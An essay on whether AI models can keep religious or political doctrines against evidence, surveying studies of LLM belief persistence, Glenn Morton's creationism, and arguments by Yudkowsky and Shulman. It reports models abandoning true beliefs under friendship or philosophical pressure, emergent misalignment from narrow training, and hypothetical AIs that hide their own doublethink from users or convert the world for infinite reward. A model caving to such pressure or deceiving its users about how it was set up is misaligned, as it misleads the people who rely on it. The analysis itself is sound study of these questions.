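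The researchers offered no evidence against any of the claims. Some of their challenges were personal, such as telling a model that it and the user were partners and that partners need a shared set of beliefs. Others were philosophical. The researchers would get a model to concede that its convictions were only statistical products of its training data, then ask how it could be sure about the moon landing.

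Every model eventually asserted one of the falsehoods or suspended judgment about one of the truths. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns. Several denied evolution or stopped endorsing it for the sake of the partnership. GPT-4o accepted that the earth is flat and described a sun circling overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models saw through the appeals to friendship and resisted for longer, but they eventually gave in to the philosophical challenges.

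An ideal reasoner would not have changed its belief. A user is equally likely to ask for agreement that the earth is flat whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The reasoner would also have already accounted for where its information came from, so it would learn nothing new from a reminder.

Sokol and colleagues compare the five claims to Wittgenstein's hinges. People who can't answer a clever argument that they have no hands usually go on believing they have hands. The models kept the claims while they could find a rebuttal and gave them up when they couldn't, which suggests that none of the five worked as a hinge for them. However, the researchers didn't test people in the same conversations.

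These results don't show that models hold implanted falsehoods more firmly than the truth, because the studies used different measures. Slocum and colleagues measured how often a model asserted a claim over many questions. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it abandoned a claim, or merely suspended judgment, in at least one of five conversations. The studies also used different models and kinds of pressure. Still, detailed arguments left false beliefs in place in one study, while an appeal to friendship overturned true ones in the other, so a model's response to a challenge can depend more on the form of the challenge than on how much evidence it contains.

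### From single claims to an outlook

Slocum and colleagues note that they tested only isolated factual claims, and that larger systems of connected beliefs might behave differently. A religion or a political doctrine is such a system. Several papers from 2026 come closer to testing one.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to answer as ten historical figures and five typical characters of past eras. They wrote 120 false statements that each person would probably have believed. Darwin's list included the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. They had the model assert one of these statements, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also checked whether the model would reason from the statement, and used a probe to measure whether it treated the statement as true. Statements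 a model treats as false typically score about 0 on this probe, and those it treats as true about 1.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is for a model with "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. The falsehoods for that model included denials of historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
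|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models that had only learned to answer in character spoke fluently as Darwin, but usually withdrew his mistaken claims when challenged, often while still speaking as him. They defended his correct claims 65% of the time. So they seem to have kept their modern knowledge while playing a part.

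The models with the deeper training also denied modern truths that the character would have rejected, 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This is some evidence that training can change a whole outlook as well as individual answers. But "many experts disagree" is very weak evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have responded to a strong case against the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that the probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it.

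A language model can pick up an outlook from training text that hardly ever states it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves. They used six beliefs, including that one is incapable and that one is capable. They trained ten models of various sizes on the reactions, then gave the models a questionnaire in which every item offered six replies, one for each belief.

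The questionnaire covered topics the training left out, such as how the model explains events and what it notices and remembers. Before training, the models chose each belief a sixth of the time on average. Training on one belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. It also changed how the models answered factual questions they had previously answered correctly. "Incapable" models answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as "capable" ones.

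This change of belief is very far from conditionalising, because a story about a late bus is no evidence of whether a language model can answer factual questions. However, Wu and colleagues studied models' beliefs about themselves and didn't try to refute them, so their results show how such a belief can arise and spread, but not how long it would survive contrary evidence.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models two surveys that psychologists use on people. One measures how much respondents see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive, and the models scored below the human average on all four. The other covers 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and the existence of a deity, and the models' answers agreed on about half of the positions.

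Telling a model in one sentence that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant hardly changed its answers to the first survey. In the second survey, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions, though it only recommended a way of looking at things and gave no new facts. So parts of a model's worldview are easy to shift, at least for the length of a conversation, although a model may also give the answers a prompt seems to call for.

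*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that people became less confident in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called the way it worked "a mystery". Models asked to play the same people matched their starting confidence, but then kept their religious confidence steady and lowered their confidence in scientific claims by more than the people had. Because the models were imitating believers, the result is weak evidence about the models' own beliefs. It does show that a model can reproduce someone's starting opinions without reproducing how that person responds to testimony.

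None of these experiments gave a model a whole doctrine and then presented the evidence against it. A test of young-earth creationism would have to include its reading of Genesis, its account of the flood and its explanations of radioactive dating, so that each part could support the others. Researchers could then present the evidence one line at a time and record which parts the model gave up. The invented story about the Kansas vote was a limited version of such a test, because the model used the story's details to defend its main claim.

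### Why a stubborn model isn't an ideal reasoner

If somebody ran that test and the model still believed in a young earth at the end, it might have started with a strong prior and weighed the evidence correctly. It might also have ignored the evidence, or explained it away without becoming any less confident.

One way to tell these apart is to present the same evidence in different orders. An ideal reasoner ends up with the same credence, P(H | A and B), whether it learns A or B first. If the order carries no information but a model's final opinion still depends on which side it heard first, the model is not conditionalising. Qwen3-32B tends to stick with whichever answer it reached early in its reasoning, which is a reason to expect that many models would fail this test, though more capable ones might do better.

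The experiments also used claims that evidence can settle. We can check the usual temperature for baking a cake in a cookbook, and how Kansas voted in the official results. A model that keeps a false belief about either after seeing reliable evidence is handling the evidence badly, whereas a model that keeps believing Gosse's theory might not be.

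## Could a far more capable AI keep a religious or political doctrine?

An AI far more capable than today's would need accurate beliefs about many things, since it could not find oil or design a drug without them. Whether it could also keep a doctrine depends mostly on what the doctrine predicts.

Hallquist's *Steelmanning Young Earth Creationism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about the strongest possible case for a young earth. One commenter mentioned a form of deism that doesn't disagree with atheism on any testable question. Another described a version of Gosse's theory in which the universe looks as if it began with a big bang. A third pointed out that most young-earth creationists also have to defend Adam and Eve and a worldwide flood, which is much harder.

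Suppose three AIs are each permanently 90% confident in a different doctrine and give the other 10% to ordinary geology. Each forecasts how many of the next 100 rocks will contain isotopes that look old. If ordinary geology is right, nearly every rock will, while under the plain young-earth doctrine each rock has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Doctrine | Old-looking rocks the AI expects |
|---|---|
| God exists but leaves no observable trace, and the earth is old | 100 |
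| The earth is young, but God made it look old | 100 |
| The earth is young and looks young | about 10 |

If all 100 rocks look old, belief in the deist's God has not made the AI's predictions any worse. Belief in Gosse's theory hasn't either, but it hasn't improved them, since the theory's predictions are taken from the old-earth view. The AI that expects young-looking rocks is badly wrong, and it will be just as wrong about the next hundred. An ideal reasoner that started out 90% confident in that AI's view would have fallen below 1% after the first rock.

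Political doctrines usually combine values with claims of fact. An AI could value equality above liberty, or the reverse, without getting any forecast wrong. But if it believed that price controls never cause shortages, or that tax cuts always pay for themselves, it would sometimes give a finance minister bad advice.

An AI could avoid these mistakes by keeping a second set of beliefs for practical work, as some people do.

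### A creationist in the oil industry

Glenn Morton became a Christian at college, and the people who converted him taught him that Christians must believe in a young earth and a global flood. He was studying physics and had never taken a geology course. In *The Transformation of a Young-earth Creationist*, Morton (2000) recounts that he then found work processing seismic data for an oil company, and the data didn't fit what he had been taught. He saw layers of sediment 30,000 feet thick, with footprints at many levels. A single year of flooding should not have left time for these to form. The middle of the sequence contained salt, which is left behind when seawater evaporates. He also saw buried mountains that had lost more than 10,000 feet to erosion.

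Morton published more than twenty pieces in a creationist journal trying to solve these problems. In 1980 he took a job interpreting seismic data, hoping a closer look would help, but his "horror only increased". He wanted a model that would reconcile his religious beliefs with what the data forced him to believe at work, and nobody could give him one. Later, measurements of continental drift disproved most of his articles.

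By 1994 Morton had given up young-earth creationism. He had asked graduates of the Institute for Creation Research's school who worked in the oil industry whether any fact the school had taught them that challenged mainstream geology had turned out to be true. One man went quiet, sighed and said no. Another insisted that there had to be one, but couldn't name it. Morton says in this account that he polled all eight graduates, but in his other version he couldn't reach one of them. The poll was small and informal, and it relied on people's memories of their own careers. But they had been taught to expect a different answer, and some of them clearly would have liked to give one.

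So young-earth geology contributed nothing to Morton's work that he could identify, but it didn't stop him from doing the work. He spent at least fourteen years interpreting rocks for a living while believing, with growing doubts, that they were a few thousand years old. The Panda's Thumb's *Glenn Morton, 1950-2020* (2020) lists three oil companies that employed him.

In *Morton's Demon*, Morton (2002) describes how he kept believing in a young earth for so long. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a demon at a gate between two rooms, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that one room grew hot and the other cold. Morton thought he had once had a similar demon at the gate of his own senses, which let in evidence for a young earth and kept out evidence against it. A person in this position honestly holds a theory that fits every fact they know about,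 and can't understand why other people don't accept it.

Morton says he would gladly have avoided geological data altogether, but his job didn't allow it. A very capable AI that people used for everything from mining to medicine would be even less able to avoid the evidence.

### Does one false belief lead to others?

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that falsehoods are hard to contain. Causes connect facts to one another, so someone who lies about one fact may have to lie about the next. If someone lies to a geologist about which beach a pebble came from, the pebble might be the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough, and the geologist would notice. A man who invents a business trip has to invent a client, and then stop his wife from ringing his boss to thank him.

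Yudkowsky's argument is about deceiving other people, but it also applies to an AI that believes something false and reasons from it. Morton's list of what young-earth creationists can come to believe shows how far the consequences may reach. It includes the claims that the sun is shrinking and that either every star lies within 6,000 light years or God created starlight showing events that never happened.

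But Yudkowsky concedes that not every lie keeps requiring more lies, and his own example was a poor one. He had suggested that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, but his follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, reports a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles come from beaches. One commenter on the original essay argued that a pebble would look much the same under a different law of gravity, because other forces hold it together. Another pointed out that if an AI lied about its goals, people might not be able to detect the lie until the AI acted on those goals.

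A false belief therefore does more harm the more other questions it bears on. The age of the earth bears on radioactivity, starlight, the movement of continents and the history of every species, whereas what an angel said to a prophet in private bears on far fewer things that anyone could check.

### Separate compartments

A false belief can also do little damage if its holder doesn't reason from it. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), Yudkowsky describes meeting a man who led a corporate project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a human. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, the man said he rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible.

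Yudkowsky thought that nobody could understand thinking well enough to build a far more capable AI and still be a creationist. One reader agreed, arguing that someone who is wrong about how natural intelligence arose will also be wrong about how to build artificial intelligence. But Yudkowsky didn't find it odd that a creationist was working on AI, since most scientists assume that their religion has nothing to do with their research.

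The story shows that a creationist could get the job but doesn't show whether he could do it. However, Yudkowsky's argument looks weaker now than in 2008, because engineers have built today's AI systems mainly by training large networks on enormous amounts of data, which doesn't require an opinion about how human minds evolved.

An AI with two sets of beliefs would have to know when to use each. If an engineer asks where to bury nuclear waste, the AI needs ordinary geology to judge how the rocks have behaved over the last million years. If a pupil at a creationist school asks how old the same rocks are, the AI needs to answer from the doctrine. The more kinds of work the AI does, the more often one conversation will involve both sets of beliefs.

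The researcher Carl Shulman expects some people to want an AI that upholds their religious or political doctrine. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* (2024), he says that hardly anyone would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them for their religion or party. But some people might decide that their faith is true by definition, notice that honest AIs tend to undermine it, and ask for one that helps them keep it. That AI would need a "contorted epistemology" to explain why it reasons one way about the faith and another about whether a program will run. Shulman calls this doublethink, and thinks one of the AI's first tasks would be to stop its user from dwelling on how it had been set up.

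### Would more intelligence make screening harder?

Intelligence helps a reasoner notice contradictions. Morton says ignorance of geology made it easy for him to become a young-earth creationist, and that isolation from the evidence helped keep him one. An AI that had read all of geology and could consider thousands of findings at once would not be shielded from contrary evidence in this way.

A far more capable AI would also be better at inventing excuses. People with Morton's demon, a metaphor for confirmation bias, spend hours searching scientific papers for the parts that support their beliefs. A commenter on Hallquist's post thought that Ken Ham, who founded the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis, was considerably smarter than most people, and cited him as an example of how wrong intelligent people can be when they badly want something to be true. Another commenter noted that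 the organisation publishes a list of weak creationist arguments that its supporters shouldn't use.

Better excuses for contrary evidence help only a reasoner that adopts them without becoming less confident in its doctrine. They don't help an ideal reasoner, because its prior already allows for all of them. A very capable AI determined to believe in a young earth would probably settle on Gosse's excuse, that God created the earth with the appearance of age, since it could then keep the doctrine and still predict every geological observation correctly.

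Screening also gets harder as the evidence gets subtler. Morton mentions that Maxwell's demon fails because it has to use energy to find out which molecules are fast. Similarly, a demon guarding the belief in a young earth can't shut out a seismic survey that counts against it without understanding what the survey means, which requires a good grasp of ordinary geology. So an AI that screened its evidence very well would have to contain an accurate model of an old earth, even if it never used that model to answer a question about the earth's age.

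### Why beliefs differ from goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent AI's only goal might be to make paperclips. Because the thesis is about goals, it does not by itself show that such an AI could hold any belief whatsoever.

The thesis relies on a distinction between beliefs and desires that goes back to Hume, which Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* explains. People should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but they can try to change the world to fit their desires. Wanting paperclips doesn't make an AI worse at producing them, but believing that steel melts at room temperature does, and that belief would hamper an AI that wanted to build hospitals just as much. Almost any goal therefore gives an AI a reason to hold accurate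 beliefs about whatever affects that goal.

That reason doesn't extend to beliefs that make no difference to any forecast. An AI that preferred Gosse's theory to an old earth would make just as many paperclips. Becoming more intelligent would therefore not push it to give up a belief that no evidence can test, just as it would not push it to change its goals.

An AI's goals can also protect a belief that evidence could test. If its designers made it want to stay faithful to a doctrine, it would have a reason to avoid the evidence, much as the agent with the dogmatic prior avoids breaking open rocks because it expects punishment. How much this would hinder the AI depends on its other goals. It could easily do without geology if it only had to compose hymns, but not if it also had to find oil.

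### Believing, professing and serving

An AI that defends a doctrine may not believe it. Shulman points out that very few scientists are willing to argue for a young earth. Cheap AI labour would remove that shortage and could produce a large, consistent and attractive body of work for almost any fringe position. The AI that wrote it could still rely on ordinary geology in all its other work.

Many people may want AIs that profess a faith. McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, expects parents to want robot carers that teach children the family's religious values. A robot could teach those values well without having an opinion on whether the religion is true.

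One way to distinguish what an AI believes from what it professes is to ask it for forecasts that have practical consequences. If it tells a congregation that the earth is 6,000 years old but drills for oil as if the earth were 4.6 billion years old, the drilling is better evidence of what it believes. But this evidence isn't conclusive, since Morton also relied on ordinary data at work and was sincere about his religious beliefs. The test also can't show whether an AI believes Gosse's theory, because a believer and an unbeliever would drill in the same places.

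Governments might go further and reward belief itself. Shulman imagines a ruling party that uses AI to raise its officials' loyalty scores. If sincere believers in the party line score highest, the party may promote people whom its own methods have deluded, and its next leaders may be unable to run the country. He thinks explaining this danger could persuade some authoritarian governments to avoid it, since they don't want to be deluded themselves.

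An AI might also serve a religion that it thinks is almost certainly false. *Could an AI be Religious?*, another forum post, argues that this could happen to an AI that maximises expected value. In the discussion, the post's author imagines an AI that wants paperclips and gives Catholicism a probability of 0.05%. It thinks that if Catholicism is true, converting everyone on earth will earn it infinitely many paperclips. The physical universe can hold only a finite number, so the calculation is

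0.0005 × infinity = infinity

and the AI sets out to convert the world.

A commenter replied that other hypotheses also promise infinite rewards, and that Catholicism is less likely than simpler ones because it makes so many detailed claims. If doing something might bring an infinite reward, not doing it might too. The author answered that the existence of religions is at least weak evidence about which acts are more likely to be rewarded.

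Even if that is right, the calculation can't rank the AI's options when values are infinite. Running the paperclip factory as usual also has some tiny chance of leading to everyone's conversion, so its expected value is infinite too, and the AI has no reason to prefer missionary work. Designers could avoid the problem by limiting how much the AI can value any outcome. Suppose the factory would make a trillion paperclips and the limit is equivalent to 1,000 trillion paperclips. Converting the world has an expected value of at most 0.0005 × 1,000 trillion, or half a trillion, so the AI goes back to the factory. With a high enough limit, it would still choose to convert people, so the designers would have to set the limit with such cases in mind.

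### What theologians expect

Theologians have mostly asked whether a robot could be religious, a broader question than whether it could keep a doctrine. In *Robots, Rights and Religion*, the theologian James McGrath considered whether very literal-minded androids would become fundamentalists. Gizmodo's *Would Artificially Intelligent Androids Be Religious Fundamentalists?* quotes his answer that this is extremely unlikely. McGrath thinks androids would quickly notice that fundamentalists claim to take the whole Bible literally but are selective in practice, and would therefore reject fundamentalism. He worries more that they might then try to enforce every biblical law in detail. He also suggests that a religious group might pay for androids built to favor its own practices, to increase its membership.

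McGrath's argument is about consistency, so it counts against a doctrine only if followers apply that doctrine inconsistently. An android could apply Gosse's theory with perfect consistency.

An AI might keep the words of a doctrine but change what they mean. Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Rajesh Sampath, who imagined a robot reading the New Testament as if it were about robots. The robot might think of Christ as a program that had always existed in the mind of God, and of his death and resurrection as the program switching off and on. Sampath argued that such a reading need not contradict the Bible or the ancient creeds. Dorobantu replies that the reading may be correct in letter but not in spirit, because a faith is more than the sentences that express it.

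For similar reasons, Dorobantu (2024), in *Could Robots Become Religious?*, doubts that AI will take up religion at all, because its intelligence is so alien to ours. Human religion grew out of human bodies, social lives and experiences, which an AI may not share. *Religious robots* (2024), an overview of articles in the theology journal *Zygon*, contrasts this with the views of Clocksin, Geraci and Jung, and describes the suggestion that religious behaviour could help AIs cope with existential challenges and with being finite. If Dorobantu is right, an AI could be convinced that God exists, as it might be convinced of a theorem, without being religious in any sense a believer would recognise.

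### If the evidence favours a religion

A capable AI might come to believe in God because the evidence supports it. If Swinburne's arguments are sound, an AI that weighed the evidence correctly would become a Christian. It would then be more accurate than an atheist AI, without holding its belief as a fixed doctrine.

The Oxford University Press essay suggests that superintelligent AIs, which would want to understand the universe as well as they could, might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that people had missed. Followers of Kant think that such knowledge can change what a rational being wants, so the AIs might abandon their original goals. If they found a God, human beings might be irrelevant to it, although people who hope for such a discovery tend to imagine a God who cares about us. The AIs might then set us aside for some higher purpose, even if their designers had made them friendly.

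People would want to know whether to believe an AI that reported such a discovery. Shulman suggests that groups with opposing views could each train an AI purely to make accurate predictions, then examine its inner workings to find out what it takes to be true. He expects the AIs to agree, as scientists from different religions already agree about when the dinosaurs lived, and he thinks every religious, political and philosophical outlook of today would need some revision. This would be a good test of a religion that makes its own predictions, but it would not decide between an old earth and Gosse's theory, or between atheism and a God who leaves no trace, because training for accurate predictions rewards both sides equally.
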